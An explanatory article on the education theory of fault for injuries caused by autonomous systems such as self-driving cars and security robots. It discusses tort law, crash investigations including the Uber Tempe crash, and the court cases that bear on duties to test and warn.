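# The education theory of fault for harms caused by autonomous systems

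## What problem does the theory try to solve?

The education theory of fault concerns who should pay when an autonomous system injures someone. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human instruction, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse security robot. William Smart and Cindy Grimm, roboticists at Oregon State University, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, present the theory in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021). They argue that the people who build and supply these systems often cannot control what the systems do, but can control how thoroughly they test them and how plainly they tell other people about the limits. If someone gets hurt because nobody ran a necessary test or mentioned a known limit, that omission can count as fault.

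The proposal answers a difficulty in American accident law, so it helps to know how that law works.

### How tort law shifts a loss

Tort law decides when an injured person can make somebody else pay for the injury. By default, the injured person bears the loss. A court shifts it to someone else only for a good reason, and for more than a century the main reason has been fault, meaning blameworthy conduct that justifies making a person pay for the harm it caused.

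Most accident cases are about negligence, the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. A duty of care ordinarily exists whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury. A defendant breaches it by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The breach must have caused actual harm, so no one can recover damages for a near miss.

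Much of this depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the risk of harm. A driver who speeds past a school can foresee a child stepping into the road. But if a car's brakes fail because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, even a careful driver could have done nothing more. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, states the general rule that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented.

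How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Call the burden of a precaution B, the probability of harm without it P, and the size of the loss L. Omitting the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a $50 guard on a machine would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected loss is $200, so leaving the guard off is negligent, though it would not be if the guard cost $500. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and the Hand formula serves more to organise an argument than to produce a number. But applying it still requires some estimate of P, the probability of harm, and a person who has no reason to think an event possible has no basis for one.

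Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, because the defendant must pay either way. For example, a company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for damage to neighboring property, however careful it was.

### Why developers cannot predict their own robots

Smart and his co-authors ask how anyone can be at fault for behaviour that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. In one of their examples, from early 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in a sleeping woman's hair, and paramedics had to free her. The robot presumably did not detect hair as an obstacle. The woman may have assumed that it would steer around her. The designers may never have considered that some people sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. It is hard to say who was careless, even though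 both the machine and the situation were simple.

Computer software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But a robot usually runs several programs in parallel, all responding to sensor data from a changing world, so it rarely receives exactly the same inputs twice. Predicting its behavior therefore depends on knowing how it will handle new inputs, and Smart and colleagues give two technical reasons to be pessimistic about this.

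One is mathematical. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control, can guarantee that a small change in a sensor reading produces a predictable change in behaviour. A simple way to write such a guarantee is this. If f is the rule that turns a reading x into an action, then for every small change d within a stated range,

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ K|d|

where K is a known number small enough to be useful. Turn a household thermostat up a little and a little heat follows; turn it up a lot and more follows. Smart and colleagues model that system with three parameters. A deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model that engineers use to interpret images, has millions, and with it the useful guarantee disappears. They go so far as to say that if such a network ran the thermostat, nobody could predict the effect of a small adjustment without having seen that exact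 adjustment before.

That is too strong, because neural networks would be worthless if they did not usually behave sensibly on inputs close to the ones they learned from. A companion paper, *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2017), makes the point better. It observes that if case b lies between cases a and c, nothing guarantees that the system's response to b will lie between its responses to a and c. Testing a neural network on two images tells an engineer much less about the images in between than testing a steel bar at two loads does about the loads in between.

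The other reason is that sensors such as cameras turn what they measure into numbers, which carry no meaning. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that represents a person in a red shirt as a blob of red pixels of a certain size. An apple can produce the same blob. A human observer would be baffled that the robot confused the two, because people have a lot of background knowledge, such as that shirts are made of cloth and wrap around torsos, and that apples are small and grow on trees. Nobody can write all of this knowledge down for a machine, because there is too much of it, people struggle to articulate it, and it is not consistent (an apple-shaped hot air balloon is an apple in some sense but not in others).

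A trained system responds to whatever patterns in its data happened to go along with the right answer, and those patterns may not be the ones a person would use. The example fits only a crude detector that works by colour and size, but the same is true of today's far more advanced image recognition.

If the detector labels apples as people, developers show it many pictures of apples marked "not human" until it learns the difference. They then worry about lighting, backgrounds and unusual shirts. Safeguards also fail in some situations. A bump sensor stops a robot on contact, but a 300-pound robot can still injure the person it hits. Lasers detect obstacles from a distance but have trouble with glass and table legs. A camera might detect the table legs but fail to recognize someone in plaid trousers. Developers could restrict the robot to a few well-understood settings, but then it loses the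 flexibility that made it worth building. Smart and colleagues compare the developer's job to coaching.

Selbst, who writes mainly about software that advises human decision-makers, warns that negligence law stops working once unforeseeable errors become the norm. Injured people would then go uncompensated because nobody had been careless in the legal sense.

### The crash that killed Joshua Brown

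Smart and colleagues' main real-world example is a crash near Williston, Florida. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that keeps the car in its lane and manages its speed. A truck turned left across the highway in front of him. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour and passed underneath it, killing Brown. Smart and colleagues attribute the crash partly to Brown, who they say was watching a film, and partly to a sensor system that misidentified the truck as a cloud. They write that perhaps the designers should have tested for this, but they ask how many more such cases there are and how anyone would list them.

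The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, did not confirm either part of that account. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), is the fullest study of the crash. It says that Brown was not attending to the road, but investigators could not determine why. They found no evidence that he was using any of his electronic devices, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged for a conclusive examination. He may therefore have been watching a film, but this is unproven. Smart and colleagues also suggest that developers should have tested back-lit white objects and warned users about certain positions of the sun. But the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told NTSB that glare was not a problem.

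As for the cloud, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had already given a more mundane explanation. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reported that the car's emergency braking required its camera and radar to agree. The camera classified vehicles using many images of their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, so the side of a trailer crossing the road met neither system's criteria.

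Engineers knew about this limit. A research project that reported in 2011 had tested automatic braking on crossing vehicles and found that it did not respond reliably. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the crash, none indicated that its system was designed to brake for crossing traffic. The agency found no defect in the Tesla, since the system had performed as designed.

In the Brown crash, a driver relied on the system to do something that specialists knew it could not do. The crash is therefore a poor example of behaviour that nobody could have predicted, but it illustrates a problem that is arguably more useful to the theory. Tesla's manual did warn drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. But the passages that NTSB quotes do not explain that the car might fail to recognise a truck crossing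 its path. On the final trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and in that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a visual warning seven times. NTSB concluded that he relied too heavily on the automation and did not understand its limits. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, added that very few owners read the manual.

NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, as the probable cause. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage for long stretches. These findings do not settle who was legally at fault, because NTSB does not assign blame and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. NHTSA had found no defect in Autopilot, but after reviewing 956 later crashes, it concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that a "critical safety gap" between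 what drivers expected of the system and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse. By then Tesla had recalled every model equipped with Autopilot.

### From controlling behaviour to testing and teaching

Smart and colleagues reason that if developers cannot fully control a robot's behaviour, the law should look at what they do control. Developers can run tests and tell other people the results. Smart and colleagues assign this task to three parties. The developer makes the underlying sensors and algorithms, the procurer assembles them into a system for a particular use and supplies it, and the end-user operates the finished product. Each knows things that the others need to know, and a party is at fault if it fails to find these things out or pass them on. Smart and colleagues sort these failures into four kinds: syntactic, semantic, testing and warning.

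The argument depends on a distinction between knowns, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Smart and colleagues do not define these terms, but their examples suggest what they mean. If a self-driving car has been tested thoroughly on paved roads but never on grass, its behaviour on pavement is a known and its behaviour on grass is a known unknown. The makers cannot say what the car will do on grass, but they know they have not tested it there, so they can warn its owner to stay off the grass without predicting a particular accident. An unknown unknown is a hazard that has not occurred to anyone, and on this view only unknown unknowns are truly unforeseeable.

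This is a clever way round the foreseeability problem, and I think it is the most valuable idea in the theory.

It does not eliminate the problem, though. A hazard may be an unknown unknown only because the developer never looked for it, so the theory has to include a duty to look and a limit on that duty. Smart and colleagues supply a limit that resembles the Hand formula. Developers and procurers must run the required tests or show that the harm a failed test would reveal is too small to justify the cost of testing. B becomes the cost of a test or a warning, and P × L becomes the expected harm from leaving a condition unexamined. Somebody still has to estimate P, but estimating the risk of sending an untested car onto grass is much easier than predicting its exact path.

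### The texts and their aims

The theory was first presented at We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, at Yale Law School on 31 March and 1 April 2017 (*We Robot 2017 Now Accepting Paper Proposals*, 2016). It was published in a law journal four years later, in 2021. Selbst cites an unpublished manuscript dated 29 August 2017 as a notable exception in a literature on AI and tort law that had mostly set negligence aside. The passage he quotes from it, on the lack of "communication, clarity, and education" between the parties, reappears in the 2021 article. NTSB adopted its report on the Brown crash two weeks after the manuscript's date, but the 2021 article still cites a January 2017 newspaper story for its account of the accident.

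The companion paper, written for the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, came in between. It is aimed more at engineers than at judges. Grimm and colleagues assume a developer who wants to build a safe system and ask how that developer could demonstrate a "good-faith effort". They propose a structured vocabulary that pairs each human term in a specification with the sensor readings and tests that stand in for it. They say this will not "fix" autonomous systems, since any reasonably complex one will behave unpredictably at some point. The change of emphasis from fault to good faith matters legally because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, so a sincere developer who tests badly can still be negligent.

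The final version appeared in 2021 in the second volume of the *Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies*. Smart and colleagues do not argue that their theory is preferable in all contexts, and they decline to choose between negligence and strict liability. They find the arguments for holding manufacturers strictly liable compelling in some settings, and allow that strict liability might be the best approach. They develop a fault-based alternative partly because courts, lawmakers and industry might find fault more attractive if they had a better language for describing it. They call the theory "a provocation" and say that it needs much more development before it can be useful.

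## How does the theory decide who was at fault?

Under the education theory, a court investigating an accident would ask who knew, or could have found out, what the system could not do, and whether they passed that information on. Smart and colleagues organise the inquiry around three roles and four kinds of failure.

### Developers, procurers and end-users

Grimm and colleagues describe the three roles more fully. The developer makes the sensors and algorithms and is largely indifferent to what anyone uses them for. The procurer assembles them into a product, and knows enough about both the technology and the job to do this without being an expert in either. The name is confusing, because a procurer normally buys things, and both papers offer "merchants" as an alternative. End-users know their own field, such as factory security. They may need training, but nobody expects them to understand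 the technology in depth.

Information travels along this chain one link at a time, because end-users deal with procurers and procurers deal with developers. For example, a night guard will learn that a laser scanner has trouble with glass only if the developer tells the procurer and the procurer tells the guard. Grimm and colleagues accept that one company may fill more than one role.

### Four ways to fail

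A robot that confuses an apple with a person in a red shirt may also mistake a white ball under a red lamp for a red ball, because its camera measures only the light that reaches the lens. Most face detectors accept a face on a poster as a real one. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that patrols an art museum at night with orders to photograph anyone it meets, and returns with pictures of the portraits.

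Smart and colleagues use the term "syntactic failure" both for the sensor's error, as when the robot mistakes a portrait for a person, and for the developer's failure to tell the procurer that such errors can happen. A court could blame only the developer's failure to tell the procurer, since a sensor cannot be careless and Smart and colleagues say that developers may be unable to eliminate its errors. The term would be clearer if it covered only cases where the system misidentifies something and the developer has not told the procurer that it might. If the developer did tell the procurer and the procurer ignored it, the procurer is more likely to be at fault.

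A developer can show care with unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. For a face detector, the developer collects representative images, marks where the faces are, and compares the detector's output with the marks. The tests show how well the detector works and which conditions the developer checked.

A semantic failure is a mistake in translating what people meant into software. A human guard told to patrol a warehouse and question anyone there after hours will not go out into the street to question a passer-by he sees through the window, or question the same employee every time they meet. For a robot guard, a programmer has to spell out both points and set the exact distance it should keep from people. A distance that suits Americans may not suit people in Japan.

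Responsibility for these mistakes can fall on the procurer, who may have described the job badly, or on the developer, who may never have explained how the description became code. Smart and colleagues concede that some semantic failures are inevitable, so a mistranslation, like a sensor error, is not enough to establish fault. They suggest checking the translation by having the robot follow a human guard for a few nights. The guard presses a button whenever he sees someone he would confront, and the developer later runs the robot's recordings through the software to see whether it picks out the same people. This check treats the guard's judgement as correct, even if he is biased in whom he chooses to stop.

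Suppose that all those recordings come from moonless Friday nights, when few people are about. Under a full moon the colours in the images change, and the software may stop recognising people. On a busier night the robot may fail to approach each person separately. These are testing failures, in which a necessary test is missing or badly done. Smart and colleagues blame them largely on the developer, but also on the procurer if it never said that the robot would work on busy nights.

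Some faults appear only when certain conditions occur together, such as a crowd and a full moon. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent already produce 1,024 combinations, so nobody can test everything.

A warning failure occurs when people further down the chain are not properly told about problems they could have avoided. Smart and colleagues give the example of cruise control that adjusts a car's speed based on the distance to whatever is in front. The sensor may fail if the vehicle ahead is too tall, has glass at the back, or is carrying something long and thin that sticks out. Drivers who think the car "knows" when to slow down are unlikely to notice the failure. A useful warning must therefore be specific. A general disclaimer that robots are unpredictable gives users no guidance and leaves them with the risk. But if a procurer clearly tells people not to use a robot outdoors,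 and they could reasonably have complied, fault shifts towards anyone who uses it outdoors anyway.

### What each party owes the others

Smart and colleagues convert these failures into four duties of communication:

1. Developers must tell procurers about potential syntactic failures.
2. Procurers must be semantically clear when they write specifications for developers.
3. Developers must tell procurers about potential semantic failures.
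4. Procurers must tell end-users which uses are acceptable and warn them of dangers they can reasonably avoid.

Under the first duty, a developer might explain that its system detects red, person-shaped blobs rather than people in red shirts, and that a blue light will make the detector fail. The third duty covers less obvious problems. To ignore people outside the window, a robot has to detect each person and determine which side of the wall they are on. If the robot is wrong about its own position, it may conclude that a pedestrian outside is inside the building.

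The list contains no duty for end-users, although Smart and colleagues accept elsewhere that end-users may describe their needs incorrectly. It also does not mention testing, but all four duties depend on it, because people have to look for limits before they can disclose them.

Some dangers remain however good the warning is. A driver may understand that she must take over in an emergency and still be unable to do it in time, which is known as the handoff problem. In such cases, Smart and colleagues write, the procurer must make the system safe regardless of what the user does, or go "back to the drawing board". They later soften this, saying that it "may be better" not to deploy the system and that procurers "might be at fault" if they do. The firmer version is more convincing, because without it a company could satisfy its duty with a warning that it knew nobody could follow. But it takes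 the theory beyond education, because a court would then be judging the design itself.

### A security robot on paper

Grimm and colleagues show how the process might work with a robot that patrols a factory and raises an alarm if it finds anyone other than the security guard, who carries a pass. The procurer begins by listing the nouns and verbs that the job requires. Beside each one, the developer writes down what the machine will actually sense or do. These are the main entries:

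| Term | What it means to the robot |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the view of an infrared camera |
| Equipment | An obstacle that a knee-height laser detects and that is not a wall |
| Security pass | A radio tag that the robot can detect within ten feet |
| Detect | The laser or camera registers a new object, and does so from several locations |
| Patrol | Visit every accessible place at a set rate, with little back-tracking |
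| Confront | Move within three feet of the person and request a pass |
| Verify pass | The scanner reads a known radio tag |
| Raise alarm | Send a wireless signal |

The entry for equipment shows that the laser can miss tall, thin objects and fails in bright daylight. The developer knows this and has to disclose it. The procurer can then change the conditions of use, for example by requiring the factory to keep thin objects in containers, hang drapes on its tables and keep the robot out of full sunlight. Or the developer can add a vertical laser. The developer also writes unit tests for these weaknesses, such as a check that the robot flags light levels at which the laser will fail.

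Next the procurer combines the terms into instructions. The robot should always patrol, confront any person it detects, verify the pass, and raise the alarm if verification fails. Though individually sensible, together these instructions make the robot confront the same person repeatedly, because none lets it recognise someone it has already dealt with. The procurer has to add another verb, "track". A similar problem arises when two people are present. Somebody can find these gaps before an accident happens by reading the specification carefully, without advanced mathematics or a working robot.

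The procurer then records its assumptions, such as that an intruder might crouch to hide, or that the guard patrols once an hour and always turns on the lights. Finally, it describes complete scenarios and defines success in each. In one scenario, a single intruder enters the factory, tries to steal something and leaves, and the robot passes if it detects 80% of such intruders. The developer can run most of these trials in simulation. Grimm and colleagues admit this is not ideal but consider it better than nothing.

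If the procurer has told the factory's owner to expect the robot to miss one intruder in five, a single missed burglar is not evidence that anybody was careless. But Grimm and colleagues offer this 80% target only as an example, and they do not explain why it would be good enough or how many trials would show that a robot meets it. If a robot catches 16 of 20 simulated intruders, it scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. If it catches 320 of 400, the interval narrows to roughly 76% to 84%. A court that accepted test records as evidence of care would have to look at the number of trials as well as the score.

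### What an omitted test costs

Smart and colleagues excuse developers and procurers from tests that are not worth their cost, and the Hand formula gives a way to decide which those are. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that a company has 1,000 security robots in service and never tested them in bright daylight. The test would have cost $40,000. It would have revealed a flaw that gives each robot a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring somebody during its working life, and each injury costs $200,000. Across the fleet, the company should expect one injury:

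1,000 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $200,000

The burden of $40,000 is well below the expected loss of $200,000, so omitting the test was negligent.

The calculation assumes that the company could have prevented the injury at little extra cost once it had found the flaw. If the only fix were a new laser at $300 per robot, testing and repair together would cost $340,000, and the formula would no longer require them.

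Whether the company must test also depends on the size of its fleet. With only 100 robots, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and the company may skip the test even though each robot is as dangerous as before. Small companies would then owe the public less testing than large ones. The duty to warn partly makes up for this, because a small company can tell its customers at almost no cost that nobody has tested the robot in daylight.

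### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted by Uber with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, a 2021 article about the education theory, proposes four questions that lawyers might ask about the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) largely answers them.

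**Did the developers tell the car manufacturer that the sensors might not identify a jaywalker?** Uber both built the driving system and put it into a car for use, whereas this question assumes that two different companies did so. As both developer and procurer, Uber would have had a duty to inform only itself. The sensors did detect Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian.

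Uber and Volvo both knew about a different problem, which was that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking could not run alongside Uber's system. The two radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems, so Uber disabled the emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash the two companies solved both technical problems and left the braking on. Better communication would not obviously have helped here, because both companies already knew that the emergency braking had been off.

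**Did the automaker properly communicate its goal of total autonomy to the developers?** The automaker and the developer were again the same company, and there is no sign that Uber's engineers misunderstood the goal. The error arose in turning that goal into detailed software. The software did not treat crossing the road as a likely aim for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object and failed to predict her path. This resembles the missing verb in the factory robot's instructions.

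The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

**Did the companies test the car in a battery of scenarios before putting it on the road?** Inadequate testing is Uber's clearest failure under the theory. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but mileage does not substitute for testing a particular hazard, and Uber knew about this one. Its operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train the operators for this, but in effect did not prepare its software. When it simulated the crash with newer software several months later, the system identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. A similar simulation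 of the old software would probably have exposed the flaw.

**Was the supervising driver aware that she should be ready to brake for a jaywalker?** Vasquez was aware. She had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. It found that she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that she looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause.

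On this last question, the rule about redesigning or withholding a system counts against Uber, because Uber had reason to know that its instructions were not enough. It would do well if the theory required only warnings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the cameras inside the cars. It also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the factors that contributed to the crash. Herzberg was outside the chain of developer, procurer and end-user, and Uber's warnings to its operators could not have reached her.

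The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber. It found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part but, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out, did not explain why. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez alone, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed the NTSB's account of the phone, saying that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

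Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Under the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023), the offence counts as a misdemeanour for most purposes unless the court later designates it a felony. Her lawyer said at the hearing that the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, 12News reported. A civil jury might have had to divide responsibility among them, but Herzberg's family had settled with Uber shortly after the crash.

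## Does existing law treat a failure to educate as fault?

American courts already hold companies liable for telling people too little about a dangerous product. The standard statement of the rule is section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law that courts often follow but are not bound by. Under that section, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

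Smart and colleagues regard this as the part of their theory most firmly established in law. It covers most of their fourth duty, under which procurers tell end-users how to use a system safely. It also applies to earlier suppliers, because section 2(c) counts warnings that "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have given. A company that makes laser scanners might therefore be liable for failing to warn that they have trouble with glass.

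Section 2(c) does not cover information that a buyer gives a seller, such as a procurer's specifications for a developer, which companies normally settle by contract.

Section 2(c) also does not mention testing, but courts have addressed it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they must test their products. The education theory goes further by treating a missing test as a failure in its own right. The injured person would still have to show that the test would have revealed something worth fixing or disclosing.

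### Is a warning enough, or must the company teach?

Education usually means more than handing somebody a manual. Smart and colleagues write that an obligation to "meaningfully warn or train end-users" is consistent with existing law, and cite lawsuits over pilot training. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the plaintiffs lost one of those cases, citing the Minnesota Court of Appeals' 2011 decision. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that result in *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2012).

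Gary Prokop, a licensed pilot, bought a Cirrus SR22 in December 2002. It was faster and more sophisticated than his old Cessna and, unlike the Cessna, had an autopilot. The price included a two-day training course, which Cirrus had hired the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation to teach. One lesson dealt with losing sight of the ground in bad weather, when pilots easily become disoriented. The pupil wears a hood that blocks the view outside, switches on the autopilot and turns the plane around. Prokop's instructor testified that he had given this lesson, but neither the course record nor Prokop's logbooks confirmed it.

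In January 2003 Prokop took off before dawn, became disoriented and crashed, killing himself and his passenger, James Kosak. He had never switched on the autopilot. A jury assigned 37.5% of the negligence to Cirrus, 37.5% to the foundation and 25% to Prokop, and awarded the two families a total of $19.4 million.

They received none of it, because the Minnesota Supreme Court held that Cirrus had no duty to train Prokop. Cirrus's duty to warn included giving adequate instructions, which it had done. Its handbooks explained how to use the autopilot, its training manual had diagrams about losing sight of the ground, and Prokop had watched slides on the subject. Nobody argued that these materials were inaccurate or incomplete. The court called a duty to train "wholly unprecedented" and refused to create one merely because an accident was foreseeable. Cirrus had promised the lesson only in a contract,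 and in Minnesota breaking a purely contractual promise is not negligence.

Justice Paul Anderson, dissenting, argued that the jury should decide what form an adequate warning must take. The foundation's director of training had testified that this lesson could not work if taught only on the ground. Cirrus and its supporters feared that a ruling against it would force even the makers of coffee pots to train their customers. Anderson replied that reasonable care depends on the likelihood and gravity of the harm and the burden of preventing it, as in the Hand formula. Under that test, a manufacturer may have to provide a lesson for a fast, complicated aircraft but only a leaflet for a coffee pot.

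Anderson's dissent suits the education theory better than the majority's ruling does. The ruling still leaves much of the theory intact, because Cirrus had disclosed the danger and explained what to do about it. If Cirrus had said nothing about the autopilot procedure, the families would have had an ordinary failure-to-warn claim. The ruling does reject, at least in Minnesota, the idea that a company must make sure its customers have learned what it told them.

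A more serious difficulty is that a procurer's duty to write clear specifications may exist only under its contract with the developer. If so, an injured bystander in Minnesota could not base a negligence claim on it unless courts recognised the duty independently of the contract.

The Court of Appeals had also rejected the claim under the "educational malpractice" doctrine, which bars lawsuits over the quality of teaching. The Supreme Court did not say whether the doctrine applied. According to the law firm AHBL, courts consider themselves poorly placed to set standards for education and find the losses from poor teaching, such as lower earnings, very hard to calculate. The difficulty of calculating losses matters little after a plane crash, but the difficulty of setting standards could be a problem for any theory that requires judges to decide whether one party educated another well enough.

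### Who has to receive the warning?

The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) offers more support for the education theory. The case concerned how information about a surgical robot, the da Vinci System, should move between its manufacturer, a hospital and a surgeon. The robot is not autonomous, because a surgeon controls its instruments remotely.

In 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was his first such operation without supervision, after two supervised ones. Intuitive, the manufacturer, advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first. It told them to avoid patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had previously had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head downward. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three lower abdominal surgeries, and Bildsten did not tilt him steeply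 because of his weight. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and other serious complications, and died about four years later.

Taylor's widow settled with the doctors and the hospital and went to trial against Intuitive alone. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Supreme Court held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot, and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors about that duty.

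Intuitive had relied on the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who then decides what to tell them. The court replied that a surgeon does not act as a go-between for the manufacturer and the hospital. A hospital has its own duty to ensure its surgeons are competent, and it cannot set sensible requirements for using a machine whose dangers it does not know. Harrison Medical Center had cleared Bildsten after two supervised operations. Other hospitals in Washington required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 operations.

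This supports the idea that different parties need different information. A surgeon needs to know which patients to avoid, while a hospital needs to know how much practice surgeons require. In the education theory both might count as end-users, and *Taylor* suggests that a procurer should not assume that telling one of them is enough. However, the court was interpreting a Washington statute that requires manufacturers to provide warnings "with the product", so courts elsewhere need not agree. The court did not consider whether Intuitive also had a duty to train, because Taylor's widow had dropped that argument. It also held that strict liability governs claims about inadequate warnings for such devices, so a patient in Washington may not have to prove fault.

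Justice Barbara Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but thought only the hospital could sue over it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, objected that the majority had not explained how warning the hospital could realistically have helped Taylor. In its view, a warning makes a product safer only if it reaches the user, in this case the surgeon.

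That overlooks the hospital's power to decide who may use the robot. A better-informed hospital might have required more supervised operations, and Bildsten might then not have operated on Taylor alone. But Taylor's widow would have to prove that this was likely. Bildsten had gone ahead despite specific warnings, and the Supreme Court said a jury could consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", which breaks the causal link between the manufacturer's failure and the injury.

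### Would better information have prevented the harm?

To win a lawsuit, the injured person must prove both that the company withheld information and that the right information would probably have prevented the injury. The claim fails if the recipient already knew the information, as the supervising employee did in the Tempe crash, and it may fail if the recipient would have ignored it.

A chain of communication can make this harder to prove. Suppose that a developer fails to tell a procurer about a sensor's limits. Imagine that the procurer would have had an 80% chance of passing the information on, the end-user an 80% chance of reading it, and a person who read it a 70% chance of acting on it in time. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is

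0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448

or about 45%, which is short of "more likely than not". Juries do not usually work this way, and some states help plaintiffs by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. But the example shows why the failure furthest from the accident may be the hardest to connect to it.

A lawsuit over a Tesla crash shows how courts handle a failure to educate. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the lawsuit was the first in a line of Autopilot cases in which the victim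 was a third party.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo claimed that Autopilot was badly designed and that Tesla had not adequately warned McGee. Tesla asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed both claims to proceed in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about something as obvious as the danger of driving without looking at the road. Judge Beth Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a jury could find was not obvious. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had also encouraged confidence in the system by releasing a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only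 for legal reasons, although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

The owner's manual disclosed far more about the system's limits. It restricted the steering feature to the same kinds of road as Joshua Brown's manual had, and warned that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for certain stationary vehicles. Bloom found that the warnings appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". But McGee had not read them, which in Florida normally defeats a warning claim, since better wording would not have helped someone who never read it.

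There is an exception if the manufacturer is responsible for the warning going unread. Tesla supplied the manual through the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the plaintiffs, the engineer Mary Cummings, testified that it was difficult to access. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee had not read it. The messages on the car's display did not settle the matter in Tesla's favour either, because Bloom considered them instructions rather than warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not that failing to do so could cause serious injury or death.

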